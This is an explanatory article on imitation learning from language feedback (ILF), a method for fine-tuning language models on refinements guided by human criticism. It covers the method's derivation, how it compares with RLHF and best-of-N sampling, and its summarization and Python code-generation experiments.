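# Imitation learning from language feedback (ILF): training language models on revisions guided by written criticism

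## What is imitation learning from language feedback, and how does it work?

Imitation learning from language feedback (ILF) is a method for training language models on corrected versions of model outputs. A person criticises a model's output in ordinary words, for example "it leaves out why she quit". A model then rewrites the output to address the criticism, and the original model trains on the rewritten text as the correct answer. Researchers mostly at New York University developed ILF in 2022 and 2023. They proposed it as an alternative or a complement to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), by then the usual way to bring a language model's behaviour closer to what people want.

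A language model is a probability distribution over texts, and it writes by sampling from that distribution. Training on internet text makes it fluent, but also teaches it to reproduce the falsehoods, insults and buggy code in that text. The simplest fix is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further to raise the probability it gives to examples of good output, called demonstrations. The drawback is that people have to write the demonstrations.

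### Comparisons, reward models and what gets lost

RLHF requires less work from people than ILF does. The model produces two outputs for the same request, and a person picks the better one. Many such choices are used to train a reward model, which learns to give the preferred text a higher score than the rejected one. Once it works reasonably well, the reward model can score texts that no person has seen. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model over many rounds of writing and scoring so that its outputs earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

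Best-of-N sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model. The language model is left unchanged and writes N outputs for each request, and the output that the reward model scores highest is kept. Each answer takes roughly N times as much computation to produce, but no reinforcement learning is needed. The ILF experiments used best-of-N sampling as a stand-in for RLHF, on the grounds that the two often perform about equally well.

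They objected to comparisons because a choice between two texts carries at most one bit of information. Suppose a person prefers summary B to summary A because B explains why she quit. The person knows what made the difference but can record only that B was better. It then takes thousands of other choices to train the reward model to distinguish whether the length, the tone or the missing explanation mattered.

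### The authors and their papers

Jérémy Scheurer, Jon Ander Campos and four colleagues, among them Angelica Chen and Ethan Perez, presented the first version of ILF in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), at a workshop on learning from natural language. In this small study, they wrote the feedback themselves on 100 summaries of Reddit posts, ran the procedure once and gave no theory for it.

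Two papers followed in March 2023, with Tomasz Korbak joining the team. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) hired annotators, collected feedback on 5,000 summaries and supplied a mathematical derivation in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023), joined by Samuel Bowman, applied the method to short Python programs in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*. The group then merged the two papers into one journal article, *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024), published in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in February 2024. By then, Scheurer had left for Apollo Research, Korbak for Anthropic and Campos for Cohere.

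### The algorithm

One round of ILF goes like this:

1. The model receives a task, such as a post to summarise, and writes an initial output.
2. A person writes feedback on that output.
3. A refinement model reads the task, the initial output and the feedback, and writes N revised versions (refinements). N was 20 in the 2022 study and five in the 2023 summarization study.
4. A scoring rule selects one refinement.
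5. The original model trains, by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, to produce the selected refinement when it sees the task.

The improved model can then write new outputs, collect new feedback and go round again, though the main experiments stopped after one round.

The training example in step 5 contains only the task and the chosen refinement, not the initial output or the feedback. Unlike telling a chatbot what it got wrong, ILF trains the model to write the corrected version directly, so nobody has to criticise its outputs once it is in use.

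Step 3 depends on a refinement model that can act on criticism, an ability that could not be assumed in 2022. Researchers tested it by asking models to delete specific offensive words from a sentence without changing the rest. In the 2023 run of this test, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter version did so 8.2% of the time. The researchers therefore used only the largest models for summaries. For code, they used a much smaller model, the 6.1-billion-parameter CodeGen-Mono, and trained a copy of it specifically to make repairs.

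The selection rule in step 4 changed over time. In 2022 it picked the refinement most similar to the feedback, based on numerical representations of the two texts. This rule suits feedback that spells out what the ideal summary should contain, as the authors' own feedback often did. Hired annotators wrote more varied criticism, and on their feedback the rule did no better than a random pick. So the 2023 summarization study asked an instruction-tuned model whether the new summary incorporated the feedback and used the probability of "Yes" as the score, averaged over five phrasings of the question. This method, called InstructRM, needs no training on comparisons, but it measures only whether a refinement incorporates the feedback, not its overall quality. Because annotators had to name the single most important shortcoming, a refinement that fixes it but introduces another can still score well.

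Code allows a stricter check because programs either pass their tests or fail them. Chen and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the sum of every other element of a list, starting with the first. The model's program returns `sum(lst)`, which adds every element, so the list [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] gives 15 instead of 9. The program fails its unit tests, so a person writes that the code "attempts to sum every element instead of every other one" and suggests slicing the list in steps of two before summing. The refinement model then returns `sum(lst[::2])`, which adds 1, 3 and 5. This program passes, and the original model trains on the task description and this program. The annotators' instructions prohibited whole lines of code in the feedback, so the refinement model had to write the Python from an explanation.

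In the summarization study, GPT-3 learned from corrections to another model's outputs rather than its own. An instruction-tuned model, text-davinci-001 (called FeedME in the paper), wrote both the initial summaries and the refinements. OpenAI's interface did not allow anyone to fine-tune FeedME, so the study fine-tuned the plain GPT-3 model instead. In the code study, the same CodeGen model made the errors and was trained on the repairs.

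### The derivation

The 2023 papers and the merged article justify the procedure in much the same way. They begin with an imaginary ideal model. For a given task, let R(x) be a score for how good the output x is. The ideal model writes x with probability

p*(x) ∝ exp(βR(x)),

where ∝ means "proportional to" and β sets how strongly the ideal model favours high scores. At β = 0 every text is equally likely. As β grows, the best texts take over.

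The real model, π, should come as close to p* as possible. The papers measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another:

KL(p*, π) = Σ p*(x) log p*(x) − Σ p*(x) log π(x).

Training changes only π, so the first sum is a constant. Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising Σ p*(x) log π(x), the average log-probability that the real model gives to the ideal model's outputs. This is supervised fine-tuning on texts drawn from p*.

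Nobody can draw texts from p* directly, so the papers use importance sampling. They draw samples from another distribution, q, and give each sample the weight p*(x)/q(x) to correct for the difference between the two distributions. A pollster who has interviewed twice as many pensioners as the population warrants does the same thing by counting each pensioner as half a person. Here q is the distribution of texts produced by steps 1 to 3, in which a model writes, a person criticises and a refinement model revises. Human feedback enters the mathematics through q, which should lie closer to p* when the criticism is more useful.

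Calculating the weight of a refinement x requires q(x), the overall probability that the process would produce that text. Computing q(x) exactly would mean summing over every output the model might have written and every comment a person might have made on it. The paper instead assumes that q(x) is about the same for all the sampled refinements, "due to the high quality of human feedback". The weights then depend only on the scores R(x), and dividing each exp(βR(x)) by their total makes the weights add up to one.

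Suppose three refinements have hypothetical scores of 0.55, 0.62 and 0.80. At β = 1, their weights are about 0.30, 0.32 and 0.38, so they would contribute almost equally to training. At β = 50, the third has a weight of about 0.9999 and the other two have almost none. ILF lets β go to infinity, which leaves only the top-scoring refinement. The method then reduces to steps 4 and 5, which keep the best refinement for each task and fine-tune on it.

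In the code study, a program scores 1 if it passes its tests and 0 otherwise, so all passing programs tie in the limit. For each task, the study used one passing program chosen at random.

### Is ILF Bayesian inference?

In the summarization paper, Scheurer and colleagues state that ILF "can be viewed as Bayesian Inference, similar to" RLHF. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing the evidence, and reweights each possibility by how well it fits the evidence. The reweighted probabilities are the posterior.

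The RLHF half of the comparison comes from Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, two of whom also worked on ILF. They begin with what goes wrong if a model simply maximises reward. The best strategy is then to write the single highest-scoring text every time, and this holds even if the reward is a perfect measure of what people want. The penalty used in RLHF prevents such a collapse. With the original model written as π0 and the reward as r, RLHF maximises

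average reward − β KL(π, π0).

The distribution that does this best is

π*(x) = π0(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this formula for r(x) and put the result back into the objective. The objective turns into −β KL(π, π*) plus the constant β log Z, and it is largest when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and points out that the result was already familiar from earlier work on control as inference. The formula has the shape of Bayes's rule. The original model is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and RLHF training moves the model towards the posterior.

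RLHF's target includes the original model's probability for a text, π0(x), but ILF's target, p*, does not. Suppose two summaries have the same score, and the original model writes one of them nine times as often as the other. RLHF's target keeps the ratio at nine to one, while ILF's makes them equally likely. ILF's target would also give a string of gibberish the same probability if the scorer mistakenly gave it the same score. Taken literally, p* has no prior, or at best one that treats all texts as equally plausible, so it would be a bad distribution to sample from with an imperfect scorer.

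In practice, ILF does not produce gibberish because it treats q as constant when it is not. Whatever the quality of the feedback, a language model can easily assign one reasonable refinement thousands of times the probability of another that is equally good. Suppose that the refinement process yields text A four times as often as text B and that both score the same. Proper importance weights would count each B four times as heavily as each A. Under the constant-q assumption, each counts once, so the model learns to write A four times as often. ILF therefore approximates q(x) exp(βR(x)), which has the same form as the posterior in RLHF, with the feedback-guided refinements in place of the original model.

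So ILF does have a prior, which the assumption hides. An appendix to the summarization paper comes close to stating this. It derives ILF a second time, using a method that alternates between improving the set of sampled texts and fitting the model to them. The resulting sampling distribution is the model's own refinements, reweighted by the exponential of their score. This prior is the model given the criticism, and it changes every round, while the prior in RLHF, π0, stays fixed. In the summarization experiment, the prior was a different model from the one being trained, since FeedME wrote the refinements and GPT-3 learned from them.

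RLHF divides the reward by its β, whereas ILF multiplies the reward by its own. Taking ILF's β to infinity therefore corresponds to setting the RLHF penalty to zero, the case in which Korbak and colleagues predict collapse onto one text. This is hard to reconcile with the ILF paper's claim that its objective, unlike reward maximisation, yields a diverse set of good outputs. ILF avoids collapse because it samples only a few refinements. The best of five is still something the refinement model would readily have written, and a different five would have produced a different winner.

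The two methods also measure divergence in opposite directions. RLHF minimises KL(π, π*), which averages over the model's outputs and penalises those that are unlikely under the target distribution. ILF minimises KL(p*, π), which averages over outputs from the target distribution and penalises the model for leaving any of them out. If the target is split evenly between two good summaries and the model only ever writes one of them, the RLHF divergence is log 2, about 0.69, while the ILF divergence is infinite. Korbak and colleagues count ordinary supervised training as divergence minimisation of the second kind, and they argue that RLHF works because it minimises a divergence rather than because it maximises a reward. On that view the two methods are related, but they have different objectives and can produce different models.

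ILF has no explicit penalty for moving away from the original model, and it is harder to say how much this matters in practice. Scheurer and colleagues found that training on refinements moved GPT-3 further from its starting point than training on human-written summaries did, contrary to their expectations. This held in whichever direction they measured the divergence. But *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties in RLHF often make little difference compared with stopping training early, and the ILF summarization models made only one pass through their training data.

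The merged 2024 article drops the Bayesian appendix. Chen and colleagues mention Korbak's result as related work and claim only that ILF minimises the KL divergence from the target distribution to the model. The algebra supports this claim if we assume that q is constant.

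## How did ILF compare with learning from comparisons and from human-written summaries?

ILF on its own did best in its first test, a 2022 pilot in which Scheurer and colleagues trained GPT-3 on corrected summaries of 100 Reddit posts and tested it on 100 new ones. They compared the trained model's summaries with those Reddit users had written of their own posts. The model won 51.0 ± 5.0% of the time, counting ties as half a win, so 100 pieces of feedback seemed to have brought GPT-3 level with people.

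The number after ± is the standard error. The true win rate usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one, here between 41% and 61%. Plain GPT-3 won 19.0% against the same human summaries, and the instruction-tuned model that wrote the first drafts won 35.0%. GPT-3 fine-tuned on those uncorrected drafts won 44.0%. This model is the best comparison for the ILF model, which won 51.0%, because the two differ mainly in whether anyone had corrected their training examples. The ILF model beat it 57.0 ± 5.0% of the time, which suggests an advantage but could be due to chance.

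One author made all the judgments behind these figures. The human summaries were easy to beat, since Reddit users tend to write them hastily (one begins "Asked my bf once if he went to go meet a girl"). The pilot included no model trained on either human-written summaries or comparisons, so it could not show whether ILF was better than those methods.

### The 2023 study

The larger study made both comparisons. Scheurer and colleagues recruited annotators through the data-labelling company Surge AI, selected 31 of them after a trial, and spent about $40,000 on the data and the human evaluations. FeedME, the instruction-tuned GPT-3 model, wrote three summaries of each post. An annotator chose the better of two, criticised the third, and wrote an ideal summary of at most 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each of the 5,000 training posts yielded one comparison, one piece of feedback and one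 demonstration, all from the same person. The researchers could therefore compare the three kinds of data using the same number of examples of each, although the three kinds took different amounts of effort to produce.

The test used 698 posts, and evaluators now compared the models' summaries with the annotators' ideal summaries. This was a much harder comparison, because evaluators preferred the ideal summaries to the Reddit users' own summaries 72.0 ± 3.2% of the time.

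The pilot's result did not hold with 100 training examples. GPT-3 fine-tuned on refinements won 19.6 ± 1.5% of the time, the same rate as GPT-3 fine-tuned on the uncorrected drafts. FeedME won more often than either, at 22.5 ± 1.6%, without any further training.

Every win rate fell because the human summaries were stronger, but that doesn't explain why ILF lost its lead over the other models, which were compared with the same summaries. The authors suspect that the feedback was the cause. They had written the pilot's feedback themselves, following instructions to comment on how to improve the summary, whereas the hired annotators could write their criticism however they liked. Other possible causes they list are the new selection rule, independent evaluators, the larger test set, and different prompts and training settings.

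The number of training passes deserves more suspicion than the authors give it. The pilot made four passes through its 100 examples, while the 2023 study made one at the same learning-rate setting. The researchers chose a single pass because more passes led to overfitting when they tuned on human summaries. But one pass through 100 examples may be too little training for the quality of the examples to matter much, which would fit the exact tie between refinements and uncorrected drafts. Nobody ran the experiments needed to tell these explanations apart.

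With 5,000 examples, ILF outperformed the other fine-tuned models. The researchers later had evaluators rank a partly different set of methods on the same test posts. The table gives the percentage win rates against the annotators' summaries in both evaluations.

| Method | Main evaluation | Follow-up evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| FeedME, no further training | 22.5 ± 1.6 | – |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FeedME's drafts | 27.3 ± 1.7 | – |
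| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human summaries | 28.9 ± 1.7 | 35.4 ± 1.8 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on refinements (ILF) | 31.3 ± 1.7 | 36.0 ± 1.8 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on feedback and refinements | – | 26.1 ± 1.7 |
| FeedME, best of 64 chosen by OPT-RM | higher than ILF | 45.1 ± 1.9 |
| ILF, best of 64 chosen by OPT-RM | – | 50.8 ± 1.9 |

### Did ILF beat training on human summaries?

ILF was probably not much better, if it was better at all. Its win rate in the main evaluation was 2.4 percentage points higher. If the errors in the two win rates are independent, the standard error of the difference is also about 2.4 points, so two equally good methods would show a gap at least this large about one time in three.

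In the follow-up, ILF's lead shrank to 0.6 points. The evaluators judged the same summaries from these two models as before, yet ILF's win rate rose by 4.7 points and the other model's by 6.5. The authors attribute the changes to noise in human judgements. If they are right, repeating the evaluation can change a win rate by at least twice ILF's original lead.

ILF did better than fine-tuning on human summaries at 100, 1,000 and 5,000 examples. The researchers had also tuned the training settings on the human summaries before reusing them for ILF, which if anything favoured the human summaries. (At 1,000 examples they used one wrong setting for ILF by mistake, with little apparent effect.) A small real advantage for ILF is therefore quite possible. Chen and colleagues write in the merged article that the summarization results outperform fine-tuning on human-written summaries, but the evidence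 firmly supports this only for the version of ILF that also uses a reward model. It is fairer to say that ILF alone did about as well as fine-tuning on human summaries.

The gain over FeedME is much clearer, at 8.8 points, but feedback does not account for all of it. GPT-3 beat FeedME by 4.8 points after training only on FeedME's uncorrected drafts. Training on the corrected versions instead added another 4.0 points, or about 1.7 standard errors. That addition is not purely the effect of human feedback, since a model can improve a draft when asked to without any feedback, and the researchers did not fine-tune GPT-3 on revisions made that way.

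### Why would model-written summaries teach as well as better human ones?

Even a tie is surprising, because the human summaries were generally better than the refinements. The authors attribute it to refinements being easier for GPT-3 to imitate. On 1,000 examples of each kind, the original GPT-3 had a loss of 1.61 on human summaries and 1.37 on refinements, where a lower loss means that the model gives the text a higher probability. After fine-tuning, the ILF model also had a lower loss on new refinements than the model trained on human summaries had on new human summaries.

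Ease of imitation does not fully explain the results, however. FeedME's original drafts had the lowest loss, 1.19, but produced the worst of the three fine-tuned models. The refinements may have balanced quality and ease of imitation, being better than the drafts and easier to learn from than the human summaries. This explanation fits the results, but it remains a guess because the study did not vary quality and ease separately.

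The authors also suggest that ILF may have done better partly because it changed GPT-3 more. They estimate that the model trained on refinements had a KL divergence from the original model of 1.10 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). The paper's text says the model trained on human summaries had the second-largest divergence, but the appendix puts it last, at 0.55 nats, behind the model trained on uncorrected drafts, at 0.83. If the appendix is right, the size of the change does not predict the win rate, because training on the drafts changed the model more than training on human summaries did but gave a slightly worse result. The measurements also used text that the models wrote without any prompt, so they are weak evidence of how much the models' summaries changed.

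Another variant did worse than plain ILF. The researchers trained GPT-3 to read a draft, write the feedback itself and then write the refinement, hoping that criticising first would help, as reasoning before answering often does. This variant won only 26.1% of the time. The researchers think that learning both tasks was too hard for the model or needed more data or better settings.

### ILF against a reward model

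The researchers trained the reward model, OPT-RM, a 13-billion-parameter language model, on the 5,000 comparisons. They trained it to answer whether a summary was excellent, with "Yes" as the label for each preferred summary and "No" for each rejected one, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. OPT-RM picked the summary people preferred in 73.4 ± 1.9% of new pairs. That is respectable, given that two annotators agreed only 70% of the time on a set of ten posts. OPT-RM also did better on this data than OpenAI's released reward model, which was trained on about 64,000 different comparisons and scored 63.8%.

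However, picking the longest refinement worked about as well as using OPT-RM. When the researchers chose among five refinements, OPT-RM's pick beat a random pick 63.3 ± 2.7% of the time, and the longest refinement did so 65.0 ± 2.7% of the time. Evaluators evidently preferred longer summaries within the 48-token limit, and part of what OPT-RM learned from the comparisons may have been this preference.

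For each test post, FeedME generated 64 summaries and OPT-RM selected one. This method won 45.1% of the time in the follow-up, compared with 36.0% for ILF, a gap of more than three standard errors. So with equal numbers of examples, learning from comparisons beat learning from language feedback in the forms the study tested.

The ILF researchers used best-of-N sampling as a substitute for RLHF and trained no model with reinforcement learning, even though OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* had already described the full RLHF procedure on the same kind of Reddit posts. They justified this substitution by pointing to WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answers questions with the help of a web browser.

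In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton, Balaji and colleagues compared best-of-64 sampling with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model for both. Evaluators preferred the best-of-64 answers to the starting model's answers 68% of the time, and preferred the reinforcement-learning model's answers to the starting model's 58% of the time. Best-of-64 was therefore the stronger method, so an ILF model that lost to it might still have matched RLHF. But one reason Nakano and colleagues give for this result is that 64 attempts let the system visit many more websites and judge afterwards what was useful. That reason doesn't apply to summarization, where the model has the whole post from the start.

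Best-of-N can also understate what reinforcement learning would achieve. In *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025), where models write programs that draw pictures, the researchers estimated that best-of-N would need about a million samples to match what reinforcement learning achieved within 1,000 training steps. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, but can do worse in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one. OPT-RM's success at choosing among 64 summaries therefore doesn't show how good a summarizer it would have trained, or whether ILF would have beaten that summarizer.

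The two methods also started from different models. Best-of-64 sampled from FeedME, while ILF fine-tuned plain GPT-3. This difference matters most with little data. With only 100 comparisons, a reward model like OPT-RM was 53.4% accurate, barely better than chance, yet best-of-64 still beat ILF because FeedME was already ahead even without the reward model's selection. ILF also got some help from FeedME, which wrote the refinements, so it is hard to say how large an advantage best-of-64 got from starting with FeedME when there were 5,000 examples. Fine-tuning FeedME on the refinements would have been the obvious test, but OpenAI's interface didn't allow it.

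Best-of-64 also generates 64 summaries for each answer, while ILF generates one. *Imitation learning from Language Feedback*, a post by the researchers presenting their two 2023 papers, attributes best-of-64's better results to this extra computation. It also acknowledges that the papers do not demonstrate better sample efficiency for ILF.

A later paper, *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), compared a method called ALT with PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm most closely associated with RLHF. ALT matched PPO on summarization with 20% of the samples and beat it at reducing toxic output. These results are encouraging for written feedback in general, but ALT is a different method from ILF, so they don't show how ILF compares with reinforcement learning.

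### Combining the two

The best system in the study used both kinds of feedback. GPT-3 trained on the refinements, then wrote 64 summaries of each test post, and OPT-RM chose among them. The chosen summaries won 50.8 ± 1.9% of the time against those of paid annotators working under the same 48-token limit, which the authors describe as human-level summarization.

This hybrid and the FeedME version both draw 64 samples, so comparing them is fairer in terms of computation than comparing ILF with best-of-64. The hybrid led by 5.7 points, about two standard errors. Scheurer and colleagues conclude that language feedback and comparisons each teach something valuable about human preferences and that their benefits add together.

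The experiment does not establish that language feedback caused the improvement, because it lacks a control. The researchers would have needed to apply OPT-RM to a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on something else, such as the annotators' summaries. Without OPT-RM, the model fine-tuned on those summaries had a win rate of 35.4%, close to ILF's 36.0%. With OPT-RM choosing the best of 64 outputs, it might well have reached 50% too. The hybrid's lead could then come from fine-tuning on 5,000 decent summaries of any origin, rather than from the criticism. Fine-tuning on refinements might also give OPT-RM a better range of summaries to choose from, which would favour ILF, but nobody measured that.

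### More than one round

The results so far come from a single round, and the researchers say in their post that they hope more rounds would narrow the gap with best-of-64. Further rounds also bring the summarization experiment closer to the method as they define it, because from the second round on, annotators criticised summaries written by the fine-tuned GPT-3 instead of by FeedME.

Scheurer and colleagues tried a second round of ILF, using 100 posts per round. They collected feedback on the first-round model's summaries of 100 new posts and trained the model further on the resulting refinements. They trained the control model on another 100 refinements of FeedME's summaries instead. The two-round model won 53.2 ± 1.9% of the direct comparisons, a small and uncertain advantage.

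The control also had a weakness, because it was trained in two separate stages. The researchers therefore built a better one by training GPT-3 from scratch on all 200 first-round refinements at once, and did the same with 300 for a comparison with three rounds. The advantage disappeared against these models, with two rounds of ILF winning 49.4 ± 1.9% of the time and three rounds winning 50.9 ± 1.9%.

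They then pooled the refinements from successive rounds and trained GPT-3 on them from scratch. With three rounds' data, this model had a win rate of 55.6 ± 1.9% against the model trained on 300 first-round refinements, nearly three standard errors above an even split. They hypothesize that later refinements are better training data, but that a model trained on one batch after another forgets what it learned from the earlier ones. Pooling the data avoids this forgetting. However, pooling two rounds' data gave a win rate of only 48.9 ± 1.9%, and they say they cannot explain why the benefit appears at 300 examples but not at 200.

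Pooling also only approximated ILF, because the pooled models never wrote the summaries that annotators criticised in the later rounds. And the tests were at a scale where one round of ILF had shown no benefit over training on uncorrected drafts, at least with 100 examples. Several rounds of a few thousand posts each would have been far more informative but also far more expensive, because people must write new feedback for every round.

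## Is written feedback a richer signal than a comparison?

ILF is motivated by the idea that a written comment contains more information than a comparison, which provides a single bit. With 5,000 examples of each, comparisons produced better summaries. This result is compatible with that idea, because a comment can contain a lot of information that the model fails to use. Even a useful comment may not be worth the time it takes to write.

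### How much does a comment say?

The comments in the summarization study averaged 20.4 tokens. GPT-3's loss on the annotators' summaries was 1.61 nats per token, or about 2.3 bits. If the comments are about as hard to predict as the summaries, an average comment carries nearly 50 bits.

A comparison carries less than its nominal one bit because people choose inconsistently. Scheurer and colleagues checked their annotators on ten posts, and the annotators agreed with the researchers' own choices 81% of the time. If the researchers' choices were always right, a label with that 19% error rate would carry only about 0.3 bits.

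Most of the 50 bits have little to do with what people want, though. "It leaves out why she quit" and "you should mention the reason she left" make the same complaint in different words. Annotators sorted their comments by type: 77% concerned coverage (missing information), 16% accuracy, 5% coherence and 2% something else. Knowing a comment's type gives only about one bit of information. The rest of the useful content is in the details, such as the fact that this woman's reason for quitting mattered. That detail helps with other posts only if the model can draw a general lesson from it.

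A comment also leaves out some of what a comparison includes. Annotators named only the main shortcoming, as briefly as possible, so a comment may not show whether the summary was nearly perfect or useless. An annotator comparing two summaries at least judges each as a whole, even without giving reasons.

### How much of it could the models use?

GPT-3 never receives the comment, so it learns nothing from any part of it that the refinement model doesn't use. The test that asked models to delete offensive words measured how well they follow feedback that needs no interpretation. Its sentences used words from a list of 25 insults plus the phrase "nice person". A model told to remove "jerk" from "You are such a jerk, and a nice person, and an idiot" should keep "nice person" and "idiot".

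The largest GPT-3 model scored highest, at 38.5%, while the two smallest scored below 2%. Instruction tuning didn't help, since the largest FeedME model scored 35.8%. Scoring required an exact match, so even a stray comma counted as a failure. Still, the feedback specified the whole answer, so a lack of information cannot explain the failures.

For real summaries, the researchers compared FeedME's first drafts with several kinds of revision on 500 posts. Evaluators ranked the summaries and separately judged whether each one fixed the main fault named in the feedback.

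| Summary | Win rate over first draft (%) | Fixed the main fault (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Revised without feedback | 59.4 ± 2.1 | 30.8 ± 2.1 |
| Revised with feedback | 63.9 ± 2.0 | 49.6 ± 2.2 |
| Revised with feedback, best of five chosen by InstructRM | 69.1 ± 1.9 | 57.4 ± 2.2 |
| Annotators' ideal summaries | 83.2 ± 1.7 | 74.0 ± 1.9 |

FeedME clearly used the comments. They raised the share of revisions that fixed the main fault by almost 19 points, about six standard errors. But they raised the win rate by only 4.5 points, roughly one and a half standard errors if the two errors are independent. Asking FeedME for a better summary without any human comments had already produced a win rate 9.4 points above 50%.

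Selection added another 5.2 points. Some of this gain also comes from the feedback, because InstructRM scores refinements by whether they incorporate it. It's unclear how much, since the researchers didn't try choosing the best of five revisions written without feedback.

Feedback appeared to matter more in the 2022 pilot. Chen and colleagues report in the merged article that the pilot's revisions beat the first drafts 50.3 ± 2.6% of the time without feedback and 60.5 ± 3.0% of the time with it. The win rate with feedback was similar in both studies, and the larger change was in the win rate without it. Different prompts might explain that change. The researchers wrote the pilot's feedback themselves, but this cannot explain it, because those revisions used no feedback.

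The figure of 74.0% for the ideal summaries is also odd. The papers describe their writers as not having explicitly received the feedback, but the same annotator wrote both the feedback and the ideal summary for each post. So in the evaluators' opinion, annotators fixed their own main complaint only about three times in four. Perhaps 48 tokens didn't always leave room, or perhaps the evaluators were inconsistent. Either way, 74% is a fairer standard than 100% for judging the refinement model's 57.4%.

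### Better summaries or just longer ones?

Some of the improvement may have come from length. Picking the longest of five refinements, a rule that ignores the feedback, worked about as well as using OPT-RM and better than using InstructRM, a model asked whether a refinement incorporated the feedback. The longest refinement beat a random pick 65.0% of the time, compared with only 56.0 ± 3.0% for InstructRM's choice.

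FeedME's drafts averaged only 29.3 tokens, compared with 41.0 for the ideal summaries, so the drafts had plenty of room under the limit. Most comments were about missing information, and adding a fact usually takes more words. Even a revision made without feedback could improve a draft just by adding information.

That doesn't make the improvement spurious. Evaluators were told to give the most weight to whether a summary captured the essence of the post, and less to whether it was concise. By that standard, a longer summary that included the missing fact was better. Length is also a weaker explanation for the fault-fixing results, because extra words fix an omission only if they supply the specific fact that was missing. Some would do so by luck, but probably not enough to account for a 19-point rise.

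The researchers give average lengths for the drafts and the human summaries but not for the refinements, and they didn't compare refinements of equal length. I would guess length explains a good part of the higher win rates but much less of the success in fixing faults.

If annotators mostly wanted more detail, an instruction to use the full 48 tokens might have achieved some of the same improvement without feedback.

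### What did the feedback cost?

Annotators took 61.5 seconds on average to compare two summaries, 182.5 seconds to write feedback and 195.5 seconds to write an ideal summary. At those rates, 5,000 comments take about 254 hours. In the same time, annotators could make about 14,800 comparisons or write nearly 4,700 ideal summaries.

The study gave both methods the same number of examples, so ILF used about three times as much annotator time as the reward model, yet it still performed worse than best-of-64 sampling. Giving them equal annotator time would probably have widened the gap, though perhaps not by much. OPT-RM's accuracy rose from 67.2% with 1,000 comparisons to 73.4% with 5,000, and inconsistent human choices limit how much further it could rise.

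Criticising a summary also saved only 13 seconds, or 7%, compared with writing an ideal one as a demonstration. The saving could be much larger for a long report, which takes hours to write but perhaps minutes to criticise. Neither ILF study tested outputs that long, a limitation that the merged article acknowledges.

These times come from 200 posts, and the researchers excluded any annotation that took less than 20 seconds or more than seven minutes. The upper limit probably shortened the averages for the two writing tasks most.

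### The code study

Code offers a cleaner test of whether a model has used a comment, because unit tests can check the result instead of a person. Chen and colleagues used Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), a set of 974 beginner-level tasks, each with a reference program and three unit tests. CodeGen-Mono wrote 30 programs for each task, and on 321 tasks all 30 failed.

For each of these tasks, annotators picked a failing program that looked easy to fix. They explained in one to four sentences what was wrong and how to correct it, then repaired the program themselves with as few edits as possible. After checking the examples, the researchers kept 195. Writing a comment and repairing the program took 27 minutes on average and cost $23.

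The researchers first checked whether CodeGen could use the comments without further training. They measured pass@10, the share of tasks on which at least one of ten attempts passed the tests. It was 13.8% with the right comments and 4.0% when the comments were shuffled so that each program came with feedback meant for another. The content of the comments therefore mattered, but a wrong comment can mislead the model, so a test with no comment would have been a fairer baseline.

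They then fine-tuned a copy of CodeGen on 44 of the human repairs to make a refinement model, and gave it comments on failed programs from 128 other tasks. It produced at least one working program for 61% of these tasks, which yielded 78 training examples. Its success rate fell as the comments addressed more bugs, so more information was harder to use, though programs with more bugs were presumably harder to repair anyway.

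Finally, the researchers trained the original CodeGen on the 78 programs and tested it on 100 other tasks. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt passes.

| Training data | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 59 |
| MBPP reference programs | 22 | 63 |
| Human repairs | 33 | 68 |
| Refinements from human feedback (ILF) | 36 | 68 |
| InstructGPT's feedback and refinements, one example in the prompt | 19 | 55 |
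| InstructGPT's feedback and refinements, two examples in the prompt | 25 | 59 |

ILF did best, but its three-point lead over human repairs could easily be chance with only 100 test tasks. Its lead over the reference programs is much larger, but written feedback may not be the main reason, because human repairs also did far better than reference programs on the same tasks. Both kinds of repair stay close to what CodeGen already writes, whereas CodeGen gave a very low probability to more of the reference programs. Much of the benefit may come from training a model on corrected versions of its own mistakes, whether a person or a model makes the corrections.

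The results with InstructGPT, here OpenAI's text-davinci-002, are hard to interpret for another reason. InstructGPT wrote the refinements as well as the comments, so either change could have caused the lower scores. Human comments were certainly better, addressing 1.8 bugs on average in samples of 50, against 1.1 for InstructGPT's. InstructGPT's entire comment on one broken program was "Great job!" But its refinements were often correct even when its comments were not, which suggests that some repairs needed no useful feedback.

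The merged article also shows that ILF doesn't depend on people repairing code to train the refinement model. Chen and colleagues kept the human comments but had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 write the refinements, with two worked examples in the prompt. Pass@1 was 34% with GPT-3.5's refinements and 32% with GPT-4's, close to the original result.

None of this shows that comments are better than comparisons, because the code study trained no model on comparisons. The closest signal it used was the one-bit result of the unit tests, pass or fail, which it used to choose which refinements to keep.

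### Was ILF sample-efficient?

Chen and colleagues call ILF more "sample-efficient than training exclusively on demonstrations", citing its 78 training examples. But producing those examples took 172 human-written comments. The researchers count only 122 of these, 44 for training the refinement model and 78 for the successful refinements. They leave out the other 50, which were written for programs that the model failed to repair.

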